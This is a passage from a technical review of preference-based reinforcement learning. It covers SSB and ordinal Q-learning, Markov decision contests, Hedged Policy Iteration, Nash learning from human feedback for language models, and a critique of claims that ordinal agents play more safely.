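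The reward function changes as the record changes, whereas ordinary Q-learning assumes it is fixed. Gilbert and colleagues therefore make the record change much more slowly than the Q-values, so that the reward function stays nearly constant while the Q-values adjust. In their experiments, the learning rate for a Q-value after n visits is about 1/n^0.55. This is about 0.022 after 1,000 visits, while the record's learning rate after 1,000 episodes is 0.001.

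Exploration could also distort the record, so the agent keeps it to separate episodes. It chooses every action in these episodes at random and leaves them out of the record.

Gilbert and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, the largest margin by which any policy beats the recorded distribution goes to zero. The agent's actual results can remain slightly worse because they include the random episodes. If a share ε of episodes is random, no policy beats the long-run results by more than ε times the largest value of φ. With ε = 0.1 and probabilistic dominance, the margin is at most 0.1, so another policy beats them with probability at most 0.55. As with ordinary Q-learning, the proof applies to tabular learning with infinite experience, not to neural networks.

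The algorithm ran for 10 million steps on each of four small problems: the dice, a grid with a built-in cycle of preferences, a car race and a television quiz. The grid has nine cells. The agent starts in one corner, and the other three corners are final states, each of which beats one of the other two. A move goes the wrong way with probability 0.2. The margin of the best rival policy, averaged over 20 runs, fell well below 0.1 in every problem.

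In the dice problem, the frequencies traced smaller and smaller triangles around the equilibrium as the best response moved from die to die. The average of past play converges, while the agent's current policy keeps changing. At any moment, the greedy policy throws a single die, which another die beats. A user who stops training and keeps only the Q-values gets that die instead of the equilibrium mixture. To recover the mixture, the agent would also need to record how often it took each action in each state.

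### Evolutionary policy search

Evolutionary policy search tunes the parameters of a simple policy formula without using Q-values. In the cancer simulation, for example, the dose can be 1 / (1 + e^−z), where z is a weighted sum of tumour size and toxicity whose weights are the parameters. In each generation, the program tests seven sets of parameters, keeps the best three and draws the next seven from a distribution that it adjusts towards those three.

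The program only has to identify the three best sets, so it can compare rollouts in pairs instead of averaging their returns. The preference-based version keeps sampling rollouts until it can determine which of two policies wins more often. With 100 rollouts for each policy, the estimated win probability is within about 0.14 of the true value with 95% probability. The program can then decide between two policies if one wins at least 64% of the time, although it needs a wider margin when it makes many comparisons at once.

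Because the comparisons can form a cycle, the program ranks each policy by the number of other candidates it beats, known in voting theory as the Copeland score. This ranking puts every member of the Smith set, the smallest group whose members all beat every policy outside it, above the remaining policies. In the dice problem, the Smith set contains all three dice, and each has a Copeland score of 1. The program would therefore settle on one of them, whereas the methods based on the game find a mixture. The program's statistical guarantee covers only the choice of survivors in one generation, not whether repeated generations lead to a policy that no other policy beats.

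The cancer simulation gives some evidence that the method works. After up to 10,000 training episodes, no competing method had both lower toxicity and smaller tumours. In a second version of the simulation with fewer deaths, the preference-based methods kept more patients alive than the methods trained on numerical rewards, but their total reward was no better than with constant or random doses. The reward function was therefore a poor measure of survival here.

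### Markov decision contests

The methods above compare final outcomes, or complete episodes of limited length. Colaço Carr and colleagues extend the comparison to tasks that go on indefinitely. A Markov decision contest has the same states, actions and transition probabilities as an MDP, but a preference margin M replaces the reward function. M measures how strongly one state-action pair is preferred to another, and changes sign when the pairs swap places.

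Each policy has an occupancy measure x, where x(s, a) is the long-run share of time that the agent spends taking action a in state s. To compare policy π with policy π′, the contest draws one pair from each occupancy measure and averages the margin:

M̄(π, π′) = Σ x(s, a) x′(s′, a′) M((s, a), (s′, a′))

The sum runs over all combinations of state-action pairs. A policy is optimal if this average is at least zero against every other policy whose long-run shares exist. This is SSB utility with state-action pairs as outcomes and occupancy measures as lotteries.

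If M is the difference between two rewards, the contest reduces to an MDP in which the agent maximises its average reward per step. But M can contain cycles. In one of Colaço Carr and colleagues' examples, a robot is judged on position, speed and stability, and one state-action pair beats another if it is better on two of the three. Suppose three pairs score (3, 2, 1), (1, 3, 2) and (2, 1, 3). The second beats the first, the third beats the second, and the first beats the third. If all three wins count equally and the robot can move freely between the pairs, the optimal policy spends a third of its time on each. Cycles can also arise when M combines the preferences of several people, even if each person's own preferences are consistent.

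Colaço Carr and colleagues prove that an optimal policy doesn't need to remember everything the agent has done, provided the transitions satisfy the unichain condition. Under this condition, each stationary deterministic policy has a single group of states that the agent eventually enters and keeps revisiting, possibly after passing through others that it leaves for good. A building with two rooms that lock behind the agent violates the condition if the agent can stay in either room forever. Adding a small probability of returning to the start from every state restores the condition.

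The proof relies on the comparison depending on a policy only through its occupancy measure. In a unichain environment, a stationary randomised policy can achieve any long-run shares that a policy with memory can. In each state, it chooses each action with probability equal to that action's share of time divided by the state's total share. For example, if a robot spends 20% of its time waiting at its dock and 30% leaving it, it can get the same shares by leaving with probability 0.6 whenever it is at the dock. The set of possible occupancy measures is also closed and convex, which guarantees that the game has an equilibrium.

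A contest between policies may have no deterministic optimal policy, unlike an average-reward MDP that meets the unichain condition, which always has one. The robot that has to divide its time in three is an example. The optimal policy for a contest still needs no memory, and Colaço Carr and colleagues prove that a program can find an exact solution in polynomial time.

### Comparing reward tiers across policies

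With a suitable margin, the contest becomes a version of ordinal Q-learning for whole policies. Suppose each state-action pair leads to one reward tier. Let M be ½ when the first pair has the higher tier, −½ when it has the lower tier, and 0 when they tie. If y(o) is the share of time that policy π spends in tier o, and y′(o) is the share for π′, then grouping the pairs by tier gives

M̄(π, π′) = Σₒ y(o) × [π′'s share of time below o + ½ y′(o)] − ½

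The sum is the pairwise win probability that ordinal Q-learning uses to compare two actions. A policy is therefore optimal if, compared with any other policy, the tier it receives at a random moment is at least as likely to be the higher of the two as the lower.

Ordinal Q-learning still differs from the contest in two ways. It discounts later tiers, while the contest weights all steps equally, although a discounted version of the contest also exists. It also averages an action's results over the alternatives in one state, whereas the contest compares a policy with each rival policy separately and requires that it lose to none of them.

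The contest also requires the designer to decide what happens when an episode ends. Ordinal Q-learning ranked a single delivery above a plan with nine deliveries and one recharge. This ranking makes sense if a new episode starts immediately, because repeating the single delivery gives ten deliveries in ten steps instead of nine. If the robot stands idle after its delivery, the idle steps have their own tier and count against the single-delivery plan.

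With only three tiers, preferences between policies can't form a cycle. In this case,

2M̄(π, π′) = (1 − y(1)) (1 − y′(3)) − (1 − y′(1)) (1 − y(3))

This is positive exactly when π has the higher ratio of time above the bottom tier to time below the top tier. Each policy has its own ratio, so this ratio ranks all policies, and some deterministic policy comes first. The three actions in the earlier example, treated as policies, have ratios of 4 for a and 1 for b and c. This agrees with the earlier win probabilities, in which a beat both b and c, and b tied with c.

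Four tiers are enough to produce a cycle. Suppose higher tiers are better and a tie counts as half a win. Policy A spends 40% of its time in tier 1 and 60% in tier 3, policy B is always in tier 2, and policy C spends 55% of its time in tier 1 and 45% in tier 4. Then A beats B with probability 0.6, B beats C with probability 0.55, and C beats A with probability 0.56. Whether an agent needs a random mixture can therefore depend on how finely the designer divides the scale.

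### Hedged Policy Iteration

For contests that are too large to solve exactly, Colaço Carr and colleagues propose an algorithm called Hedged Policy Iteration (HPI). In each round, the agent measures how much better each state-action pair is than a random pair from its own current policy:

c(s, a) = Σ x(s′, a′) M((s, a), (s′, a′))

This number is the reward. When the margin compares tiers, the reward for a tier is its rank among the tiers the agent currently receives, on a scale from 0 to 1, minus one half. If the agent spends 10% of its time in tier 1, 60% in tier 2 and 30% in tier 3, the rewards are −0.45, −0.1 and 0.35. The rewards always average zero over the agent's current behaviour, so the agent earns a positive average only by improving on it.

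The agent then computes Q(s, a), the expected sum of these rewards after taking action a in state s and following the current policy. No discount is necessary because the expected reward approaches zero as the agent settles into its usual behaviour. The next policy is

new probability of a in s ∝ old probability × exp(ηQ(s, a))

where η is the learning rate. If two actions each have probability 0.5, their Q-values are 1 and 0, and η is 0.5, the new probabilities are 0.62 and 0.38. Fictitious play jumps straight to the best response, while HPI shifts probability gradually. Its opponent is also the current policy rather than the average of past play.

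The individual policies may keep circling, as they do in SSB Q-learning. HPI therefore averages the occupancy measures from all rounds and returns the stationary policy that matches the average. After K rounds with a suitable learning rate, the margin by which the best rival beats this policy is at most

4 · M_max · τ · √(log|A| / K)

Here M_max is the largest possible margin and |A| is the number of actions. The constant τ reflects how long policies take to settle into their long-run behaviour. Besides the unichain condition, the proof requires aperiodic transitions, which rule out policies that send the agent round its states in a fixed cycle.

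With M_max = 1, τ = 10 and 4 actions, the bound guarantees a margin below 0.1 after about 222,000 rounds, and guaranteeing half that margin takes four times as many. The number of states doesn't appear in the formula, but τ may be larger when there are many states. This is a worst-case bound, so the algorithm may do much better in practice. The bound assumes the agent computes the occupancy measure and the Q-values exactly in each round.

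The deep-learning version estimates both from samples. By default it also returns the last policy instead of the average, so the theorem doesn't cover it. A variant called HPI-Clip limits how far each update can change the policy, as PPO does. HPI-Clip's training objective is the same as PPO's when the margin is a difference in rewards.

### Tests on simulated robots

Colaço Carr and colleagues compared both versions of HPI with Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPPO), an earlier method by Swamy and colleagues that also looks for an unbeaten policy but receives its preference signal only at the end of an episode. They tested the algorithms on 13 tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, with up to 2,048 steps per episode. They trained each algorithm with 10 random seeds and measured learning speed by the area under the learning curve.

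They conclude that HPI and HPI-Clip learn significantly more efficiently than SPPO, because in 12 of the 13 tasks their 95% confidence intervals exceed or overlap with SPPO's. This is weak evidence, since two algorithms that perform equally well would usually have overlapping intervals too. The more detailed results in the appendix are stronger evidence. HPI-Clip's interval is entirely above SPPO's in 9 tasks, and HPI's is in 8, while SPPO's is entirely above each of theirs in only one task.

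In 11 of the tasks, however, the preference margin is a difference in rewards, so these tasks are a poor test of how the algorithms handle cycles. They mainly show the advantage of comparing at every step over giving one signal for the whole episode. A further experiment supports this interpretation. When the experimenters averaged HPI-Clip's signal over longer and longer stretches of an episode, performance fell in most environments and came to match SPPO's. A user who can judge only complete episodes couldn't supply the step-by-step signal.

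The other two tasks do contain cycles. In one, the margin favours moving the tip of a robot arm anticlockwise and further from the centre, and the best policy moves the tip in a circle. In the other, a walking robot is always in one of three conditions, according to whether height, speed or stability is its strongest feature. Height beats speed, speed beats stability and stability beats height, so the best policy spends a third of its time in each condition.

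Both versions of HPI learned faster than SPPO on these two tasks. The arm learned to trace a large circle, and the walker divided its time more evenly during training. To estimate how far each policy was from optimal, the experimenters trained a PPO agent to beat it. That agent may not find the strongest rival, so this method can make a policy look closer to optimal than it is. The visible behaviour of the arm and the walker is a useful check, but it covers only two tasks.

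HPI and HPI-Clip kept their advantage over SPPO in another test, where the algorithms had to learn the preferences from 100,000 sampled comparisons instead of receiving the true margin. HPI-Clip's interval was entirely above SPPO's in 7 of the 11 standard tasks, and HPI's interval was entirely above SPPO's in 8. Both were also ahead of SPPO in the two tasks with cycles.

### Language models

The best-known use of the game between policies is training language models. Munos and colleagues introduced Nash learning from human feedback in 2024. The policy is a language model, the outcome is its answer to a prompt, and a second model predicts which of two answers people would prefer. The goal of training is a language model whose answers no other model's beat on average. Such a model exists even when disagreements among raters produce a cycle of preferences.

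This problem is usually short, with one prompt and one answer. Colaço Carr and colleagues say that on short problems, methods of this kind consistently outperform those that maximise a scalar reward. They cite four papers from 2024 and 2025, but their own experiments don't include language models. They argue for an infinite horizon because a conversation has no fixed length. Shani and colleagues had already extended the approach to conversations in 2024 by comparing the conversations' final states. In 2026, Wu and colleagues published a version that compares the model's choices at each step, together with the history that led to them.

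Some of this work tries to avoid averaging, because keeping the average of many large models takes a lot of computing resources. Wang and colleagues' Magnetic Preference Optimization (2025), for example, is a method whose last model converges to the equilibrium.

The result also depends on what the preference margin measures. Suppose model 1's answers always have a utility of 0. Model 2's answers have a utility of 1 on 80% of prompts and −10 on the rest, for an average of −1.2. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a rater chooses model 2's answer 73% of the time on the first group of prompts, almost never on the second, and about 58% of the time overall. If the margin is the probability of being chosen minus one half, model 2 wins despite its lower average utility.

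Colaço Carr and colleagues describe an alternative for cases where people's choices do follow the Bradley-Terry model. The program replaces the difference in utility in the model's formula with M(x, y) and fits M to the choices. With enough data, M equals that difference, and the unbeaten policy is the one with the highest average utility. In this example, the same comparisons would favour model 1.

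## Whether good choices in each state make a good policy

An agent that maximises expected return can pick the best action in each state separately and still get the best policy. This works because expected return satisfies the optimality principle, which means that every part of an optimal plan is optimal from the point where it starts. Ordinal Q-learning also chooses state by state, but it ranks actions by statistical superiority, which can violate this principle.

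### A plan with a choice the agent would want to change

*Complexity of Solving Decision Trees with Skew-Symmetric Bilinear Utility* (Gilbert and Spanjaard, 2017) illustrates the problem with a decision tree based on the Allais paradox. With probability 0.75, the agent gets nothing and the episode ends. Otherwise, it chooses between $3,000 for certain and a gamble that pays $4,000 with probability 0.8 and nothing with probability 0.2.

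Most people who face this choice directly take the $3,000. But from the start of the tree, the safe plan gives a 25% chance of $3,000 and the gambling plan gives a 20% chance of $4,000, and most people prefer the gambling plan. Someone with both preferences would plan at the start to gamble, but would rather take the $3,000 on reaching the choice.

The independence axiom of expected utility rules this out, because the two plans differ only in the quarter of cases where the agent reaches the choice.

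An agent that counts wins faces a similar conflict in the opposite direction. Once the agent reaches the choice, the gamble beats the certain $3,000 with probability 0.8. From the start, the gambling plan wins with probability 0.2, and the safe plan wins when it pays and the gambling plan doesn't, with probability 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2, so the plans tie. If the chance of reaching the choice is 10% instead of 25%, the gambling plan wins with probability 0.08 and the safe plan with probability 0.1 × 0.92 = 0.092. The safe plan is now better from the start because both plans usually pay nothing, so winning depends mostly on how often a plan pays. But the agent will still gamble if it reaches the choice.

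This conflict can arise without a cycle of preferences, which can't occur with only three outcomes. Gilbert and Spanjaard also describe weighted expected utility, which gives each lottery a single score, the ratio of two averages, and so can't produce cycles. With their choice of functions, the certain $3,000 scores higher than the gamble (0.808 against 0.800), but the gambling plan scores higher than the safe plan when both are evaluated from the start (0.200 against 0.152).

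In ordinal Q-learning, the shares of time spent in each tier can be treated as probabilities. Suppose higher tiers are better, and a robot spends 45 steps in tier 1 before choosing between five steps in tier 2 and four steps in tier 3 plus one in tier 1. Without discounting, the second option beats the first with probability 0.8 over those last five steps. Over all 50 steps, the first plan spends 10% of its time in tier 2 and the second spends 8% in tier 3, with the rest in tier 1, so the first plan wins with probability 0.092 and the second with probability 0.08. The robot still picks the second option because it counts only what happens from the current state on.

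### Money pumps and commitment

An agent that decides again at each step can also be exploited by a money pump. In Gilbert and Spanjaard's version, the agent starts with die A and can pay to swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A. If it considers one offer at a time, it accepts all three, so it pays three times and ends up with die A again.

Gilbert and Spanjaard direct this argument at a "sophisticated" agent, which predicts its own later choices and works backwards from them. But if such an agent knows about all three offers, it avoids most of the loss. While holding C, it foresees that taking B will lead it to A, which loses to C, so it refuses the second swap and keeps C after paying one fee.

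Looking ahead creates another problem, which Gilbert and Spanjaard attribute to work by Hammond in 1988. If a sophisticated agent's preferences violate independence, it may choose a plan that is clearly worse than another one available. Suppose the agent can either enter the tree with a 10% chance of reaching the choice or take a lottery with a 10% chance of $1. It predicts that it would gamble in the tree, so it compares the lottery with an 8% chance of $4,000. Only the ranking of outcomes matters, and the lottery gives the better outcome with probability 0.092, against 0.08 for the gamble. The agent therefore takes the lottery, even though the tree included a plan with a 10% chance of $3,000.

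A "resolute" agent avoids both problems by choosing a complete plan at the start and following it. It enters the tree and takes the $3,000 if it gets the chance. It never pays three fees to end up with die A, because it can keep A from the start for free. Gilbert and Spanjaard study a version called "dictatorship of the root", in which only the comparison at the start counts. In another version, the agent looks for a compromise between its preferences at the start and those it will have later.

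Commitment requires the agent to take actions that it would reject if it compared its options again from its current state. The agent must also remember where it started. An agent that starts at the choice between $3,000 and the gamble should gamble, but one that had only a 10% chance of reaching that choice should take the money, even though both are now in the same state.

An agent can keep the commitment by fixing the values of outcomes at the start. The safe plan in the 10% tree pays nothing 90% of the time and $3,000 the rest. Suppose the agent values each outcome by its chance of beating a random result of this plan minus its chance of losing to one. Getting nothing is then worth −0.1, $3,000 is worth 0.9 and $4,000 is worth 1. At the choice, the certain $3,000 is worth 0.9 and the gamble is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−0.1) = 0.78, so the agent takes the $3,000. If it recalculated the values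 on reaching the choice, it would gamble.

SSB Q-learning keeps its values fixed in this way throughout each episode, but ordinal Q-learning doesn't. Fixed values also have a drawback if the agent discovers partway through an episode that its model of the environment was wrong. It should then revise its plan, so it needs to distinguish new information about the environment from the mere fact of having reached a particular state.

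### Which goals an agent can optimise state by state

Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, asked which goals besides expected return an agent can optimise exactly by working backwards from the last step. They considered MDPs with finitely many states and actions, a fixed number of steps and no discounting. A goal here is any rule that assigns a number to a distribution of returns, such as the mean, the median or the average of the worst 10%.

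The method, called dynamic programming, starts at the last step. In each state, the agent works out the full distribution of returns for every action, given the choices it has already fixed for later steps, and keeps the action with the highest number. Marthe and colleagues prove that, among goals that change continuously with the distribution, this finds an optimal policy in every such MDP only for the generalised means

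U(R) = (1/λ) log E[exp(λR)]

and for goals that rank distributions in the same order. As λ approaches zero, U becomes the ordinary mean. A negative λ makes the agent avoid risk and a positive one makes it seek risk. For a coin flip between 0 and 100, the ordinary mean is 50, and the generalised mean with λ = −0.02 is about 28.

The proof first considers a chance event followed by a choice, as in the Allais tree. If a goal violates independence, there is a tree in which the option that looks best at the time of the choice is not the best when judged from the start. The goal must therefore satisfy independence, so by the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem it ranks distributions by the expected value of some utility function f of the return.

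Next, suppose the agent receives a fixed reward before the choice. An agent that works backwards ignores this reward when choosing, so adding the same amount to every return must not reverse its preference. Square-root utility fails this test. An agent with nothing prefers a certain 45 to a coin flip for 100 or nothing. If it has already received 100, the certain option has a utility of √145 ≈ 12.04, while the coin flip has an average utility of (√100 + √200)/2 ≈ 12.07, so it prefers the coin flip.

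To find the utilities that pass, Marthe and colleagues take an amount m(h) that is exactly as good as a coin flip between 0 and h. The two options must stay equally good when any amount x is added to both:

½f(x) + ½f(x + h) = f(x + m(h))

Differentiating twice with respect to h and setting h to zero gives f″(x) = βf′(x) for some constant β. The only solutions are straight lines and exponentials, which correspond to the ordinary and generalised means. Exponentials satisfy the condition because adding c to every return multiplies every exp(λR) by the same factor, exp(λc).

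The result also applies to distributional reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns the whole distribution of returns. Learning the distribution doesn't enlarge the set of goals the agent can optimise exactly in this way. Marthe and colleagues note that in some experiments, agents that used other goals still achieved a higher average return or learned faster, perhaps because the goal changed how they explored.

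With discounting, the exponential goals no longer qualify as they stand, and the agent has to change λ from step to step, so its policy depends on time. The agent can optimise other goals by adding its running total of rewards to the state, but this takes much more computation. The theorem doesn't cover the median, which isn't continuous, but the median still fails because it violates independence.

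The theorem doesn't cover the superiority measure either, because an action's score depends on the other actions as well as on its own distribution. But the argument about a chance event before a choice still applies. In the 10% tree, comparing win probabilities at the choice favors the gamble, even though the gamble loses to the safe plan when the two are compared from the start. Working backwards with these comparisons therefore can't guarantee a plan that is best from the start.

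Comparing every outcome with one fixed distribution, as SSB Q-learning does within an episode, restores independence. An agent can also still compare whole policies, so the theorem doesn't show that pairwise goals are mistaken or impossible to optimise.

### How the available actions change the choice

Because superiority depends on which actions are available, adding an action can change which of the others ranks first. If the agent can throw only die A or die C, C scores 21/36 and A scores 15/36, so the agent throws C. Once die B is available, A scores 40/72, C 36/72 and B 32/72, so the agent throws A. Adding B changes the choice, even though B has the lowest score, because A beats B more often than C does.

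The money-pump argument doesn't apply to superiority while the set of actions stays fixed, but it can apply when the set changes. Suppose the agent holds C. When B is available, it pays a fee to swap C for A. When B is withdrawn, it pays another fee to swap A back for C. Someone who controls the options can repeat this indefinitely.

Adding duplicate actions can also change the agent's choice. If two extra copies of A join the three dice, each A scores 76/144 and C scores 78/144, so the agent switches back to C. A designer who divides a range of forces into separate actions could cause the same effect by spacing them unevenly.

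It makes sense for an action's score to depend on the alternatives if they represent real opponents. But when a robot is choosing how to cross a room, the score of the movement it chooses depends on comparisons with movements that nobody will make.

Adding B to A and C also changes the unbeaten mixed policy. But removing an option that the mixture never uses leaves it unbeaten, because it is then compared with fewer alternatives. Under superiority, by contrast, an option that the agent never chooses can decide the result.

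### Whether ordinal Q-learning converges

Zap and colleagues provide experiments but no convergence theorem for ordinal Q-learning. The convergence proof for ordinary Q-learning relies on the fact that if no estimate in the next state changes by more than 1, the highest estimate can't change by more than 1 either. In ordinal Q-learning, a tiny change in the estimates can change which action has the highest score, and the agent then passes back a completely different vector.

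A variation on the dice shows that this can prevent the agent from settling on a preferred action. There is one state with three actions, and each action rolls a different die, gives the number rolled as the reward tier, and returns the agent to the same state. With γ = 0.9, as in Zap and colleagues' experiments, 10% of the discounted count for an action comes from its own roll and 90% from the rolls that follow. If the agent currently prefers A, the distribution for C is therefore 10% from C's die and 90% from A's.

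The table shows the scores after the vectors have fully adjusted to each preference.

| Die the agent prefers | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Die it prefers next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.506 | 0.478 | 0.516 | C |
| C | 0.489 | 0.511 | 0.500 | B |
| B | 0.522 | 0.494 | 0.484 | A |

The agent cannot settle on one die, because the vectors would then approach the values in that die's row and another die would have the highest score. The vectors must therefore either keep changing or approach an exact tie for the highest score, where the smallest error can switch the agent from one die to another.

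The example also works in deterministic environments, for which Zap and colleagues define their method. Instead of leading to a random outcome, each action could start a fixed loop of six steps whose tiers match the faces of a die. If γ is close enough to 1, the agent's preferences follow the same cycle.

Convergence is easier if the agent never returns to a state within an episode. With enough visits and suitable learning rates, the vectors for the last choice settle first, then those for the choice before it, and so on back to the start. This works as long as no two actions tie for the highest score. Suppose there are only two actions, one that always leads to tier 2 and one that leads to tier 1 or tier 3 with equal probability. Both score 0.5, so random errors decide which one the agent prefers, and the earlier state receives (0, 1, 0) at some times and (0.5, 0, 0.5) at others. Ties are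 harmless in ordinary Q-learning because tied actions pass back the same value.

The experiments on CartPole and Acrobot can't show how common these failures are. A cycle of preferences needs at least four tiers, and those tasks probably had only two.

### When comparisons can identify the best policy

Some methods use comparisons to look for the policy with the highest expected reward. *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) shows that even perfectly accurate comparisons of trajectories may not identify that policy. In the paper's example, the agent chooses one of three actions and then receives a hidden reward. A judge compares two trajectories and always picks the one with the higher reward.

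| Action | Reward | Mean reward | Win probability against x | Against y | Against z | Superiority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 with probability 0.2, otherwise 0.01 | 0.208 | – | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| y | 0.02 | 0.020 | 0.80 | – | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| z | 0.5 with probability 0.6, otherwise 0 | 0.300 | 0.48 | 0.60 | – | 0.54 |

Each action loses to one of the others, so the comparisons don't give a unique winner. Superiority ranks the actions, but it puts y first, even though y's mean reward is less than a tenth of either alternative's.

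Xu and colleagues restore a unique winner by assuming that if one policy has a higher expected reward than another from some state, it wins more than half of their comparisons, by a margin at least proportional to the difference in expected reward. The policy that beats all others is then the one that maximises expected reward. The assumption holds if the probability of preferring a trajectory rises linearly with its advantage in reward, or if transitions are deterministic and the better trajectory always wins with the same probability above one half.

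The assumption also makes it safe for the algorithm to use a simulator to work backwards from the last step. In each state, it tries pairs of actions, follows the best policy found so far for the remaining steps, and requests a comparison of the two resulting trajectories. A dueling bandit algorithm, which finds the best of several options from noisy comparisons, chooses which pairs to try.

Let S be the number of states, A the number of actions and H the number of steps in an episode. To come within ε of the highest expected reward with probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm needs a number of comparisons of order

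(H²SA / ε²) log(S/δ)

This result also requires that, when any three policies are ranked, the preference for the best over the worst be at least as strong as the preference between either neighbouring pair. Halving ε takes four times as many comparisons. Any algorithm needs at least about SA/ε² comparisons in the worst case, and the bound in this result is roughly H² times that.

Without a simulator, the agent first has to reach the states it wants to test. Xu and colleagues give it an artificial reward of 1 for reaching a chosen state, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm learns how to get there. The number of comparisons stays of the same order as with a simulator, but the agent takes many more steps in the environment. Another version takes fewer steps but usually needs more comparisons, which suits problems where human judgements are easier to get than trials.

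Novoseller and colleagues' square-root guarantee applies only after enough experience, and Xu and colleagues point out that the amount required could grow exponentially with episode length. Xu and colleagues tested their own algorithm against Novoseller and colleagues' method and another earlier method on a 4 × 4 grid and on random MDPs with 20 states, repeating each experiment 32 times. Their algorithm did better in both environments, except that all three performed similarly on the grid when the preferences were very noisy. The assumption about policies can fail when the judge is almost always right, as it was in some of the random MDPs, so the guarantee doesn't cover all of these results.

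*Human-in-the-loop* (2022), a later paper, extends the analysis to agents that learn general functions instead of tables. Its algorithm keeps a set of policies that could still be nearly optimal and repeatedly runs the most informative pair. The paper gives an upper bound on regret (the total shortfall against a benchmark policy during learning) and a lower bound for the linear case.

### Comparing actions in every state while preferences change

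In *From Dueling Bandits to Episodic MDPs*, Tsuchiya, Ito and Luo (2026) study comparisons within each state instead of between trajectories. Their example is a website that shows a user two items and observes which one they click. The pair also influences what the user wants next, so it can affect the next state. The agent chooses a pair in every state it visits and sees only the result of a noisy comparison.

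Preferences may contain cycles and may change arbitrarily between episodes, but their sequence must be fixed before learning begins. Each item's Borda score here averages over all K items, including the item itself. The loss for a pair is 1 minus the average of its two scores, and the loss for an episode is the sum over all its steps. The benchmark is the single policy with the lowest total loss over all episodes in hindsight, among policies that depend only on the current state.

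If the agent knows the transition probabilities, its expected regret after T episodes is, up to logarithmic factors, at most of order

(H³SK)^(1/3) × T^(2/3)

or HT if that is smaller. Tsuchiya and colleagues prove a matching lower bound for H ≥ 3, K ≥ 5 and S ≥ 2H, so no algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case. With 10 steps, 50 states, 5 items and a million episodes, the expression gives about 0.63 per episode, ignoring constants and logarithms. Halving this takes eight times as many episodes, compared with four when regret grows as the square root of experience.

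Learning is slow because the agent has to show random pairs to estimate Borda scores. Some of these pairs are poor, and they can also lead to worse states for the rest of the episode. If the pair had no effect on the next state, the bound would contain H² instead of H³. When the agent must also learn the transition probabilities, the bound gains only terms that grow more slowly with T. A second algorithm replaces a large optimisation problem in each episode with a simple update in each state, but its bound is larger by a factor of H^(1/3)K^(2/3).

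This setting avoids the failure in the Allais tree because the preferences in each episode fix the loss for every pair in every state, whatever the agent does later. Losses can therefore be added, and dynamic programming works as usual. In ordinal Q-learning, however, an action's score depends on everything that follows it.

But adding Borda scores from different states assumes they are comparable. Suppose one state offers an acceptable item and a terrible one, and another offers two equally excellent items. If an item's comparison with itself counts as half a win, the acceptable item scores (0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.75, while each excellent item scores 0.5. The loss is 0.25 in the first state when the acceptable item fills both positions, and 0.5 in the second state for any pair. If nothing else differs, the benchmark policy will steer users towards the state with the worse items.

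## Behaviour in risky and critical states

Zap and colleagues claim that ordinal Q-learning plays more safely than ordinary Q-learning. Their evidence is the gap between the score of the best action and the scores of the alternatives. A large gap indicates a critical state, in which the choice of action strongly affects what follows. In CartPole, for example, the direction of the next push hardly matters while the pole is upright but matters a great deal once the pole leans far to one side. An agent that rarely encounters large gaps may therefore be avoiding critical states.

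### What the shrinking gap shows

Zap and colleagues averaged the gaps over 10 runs of each Q-learning agent. In CartPole, the relative difference between the ordinal agent's two scores fell towards zero in runs of both 400 and 10,000 episodes. The ordinary agent's Q-values did not converge this way within 400 episodes. In Acrobot, the ordinal agent's gap narrowed, while the ordinary agent learned a policy with a large gap. They conclude that the ordinary agent enters critical states more often.

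They didn't count visits to dangerous states, though, so the conclusion depends on how well the gap reflects that count. One problem is that the two agents' gaps are on different scales. Suppose the pole will fall on the tenth step after one push and on the twentieth after the other. Each upright step earns 1 and the fall earns 0, with γ = 0.9. The Q-values are 6.13 and 8.65, so the lower one is 29% below the higher. The superiority scores for these pushes are 0.478 and 0.522, a difference of only 8%. An ordinal agent would therefore show a smaller gap than an ordinary one even if both faced the same danger.

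A small gap can also mean that the two actions are equally bad. If the pole has tipped so far that it will fall on the next step whatever the agent does, the two scores tie, as they do when the pole is perfectly upright.

In Acrobot, a near-tie may only mean that the agent has learned little. All the actions it has tried tie until it first reaches the goal, and the ordinal agent reached the goal in only about 30% of episodes even after 10,000 of them. "Safe" is also an odd word for this task, because the agent can fail only by running out of time. To succeed, it has to swing the arm into positions where the choice and timing of a push matter, so entering critical states may be part of a good policy.

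The difference between the two agents' gaps in CartPole may simply reflect how quickly they learned, not how they treat risk. An agent loses points in CartPole only when an episode ends early, because the pole falls or the cart moves too far from the centre, so an agent that has learned the task better will also look safer. After 400 episodes, the ordinal agent also had the higher score. With more training, the ordinary agent's gap went to zero too, and Zap and colleagues say that it eventually learns a safe policy as well.

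### A measurement that could settle it

Zap and colleagues could have compared the gaps in the same units without running new experiments. Multiplying the ordinal agent's tier counts by the original rewards gives Q-values, and the difference between two of these would be on the same scale as the ordinary agent's gap.

But learned values can be wrong, so a better test would measure what happens when the agent makes a mistake. *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (Grushin, Woods and colleagues, 2024) defines the "true criticality" of a moment as the expected loss of return if the agent takes n random actions before going back to its policy. To estimate it, a program saves the state, lets the agent play on as usual and records the discounted reward. It then returns to the saved state many times, replaces the next n actions with random ones and averages the results. The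 estimate is the normal result minus this average.

With γ = 0.9, the program can stop each trial after 44 steps and should miss only about 1% of the difference, if later rewards are similar to earlier ones. When there are two actions and n is 1, the random action matches the agent's own choice half the time, so true criticality is half the gap between the correct Q-values. For larger n, true criticality also depends on whether the agent can recover from several mistakes in a row.

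Grushin and colleagues warn that gaps between action scores can be small in a critical state and large in a harmless one, so a user can't judge from their size how serious a mistake would be. But after checking the gaps against true criticality, they were able to use them to estimate a safety margin, the number of random actions an agent can take before its expected loss is likely to exceed a chosen limit. In the video game *Beamrider*, 47% of one agent's losses occurred in the 5% of moments with the smallest margins.

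To test the safe-play claim fairly, experimenters would train both agents to the same score, turn off exploration and start them from the same positions. They could then compare the true criticality of the states each agent visits, using the same rewards for both, and count how often the pole leans beyond a fixed angle. The claim would be supported if the ordinal agent spent less time in highly critical states.

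Even then, CartPole couldn't show how the superiority measure handles serious risk, because the task probably has only two tiers of outcome and a choice between a small gain and a large loss needs at least three.

### Two gambles

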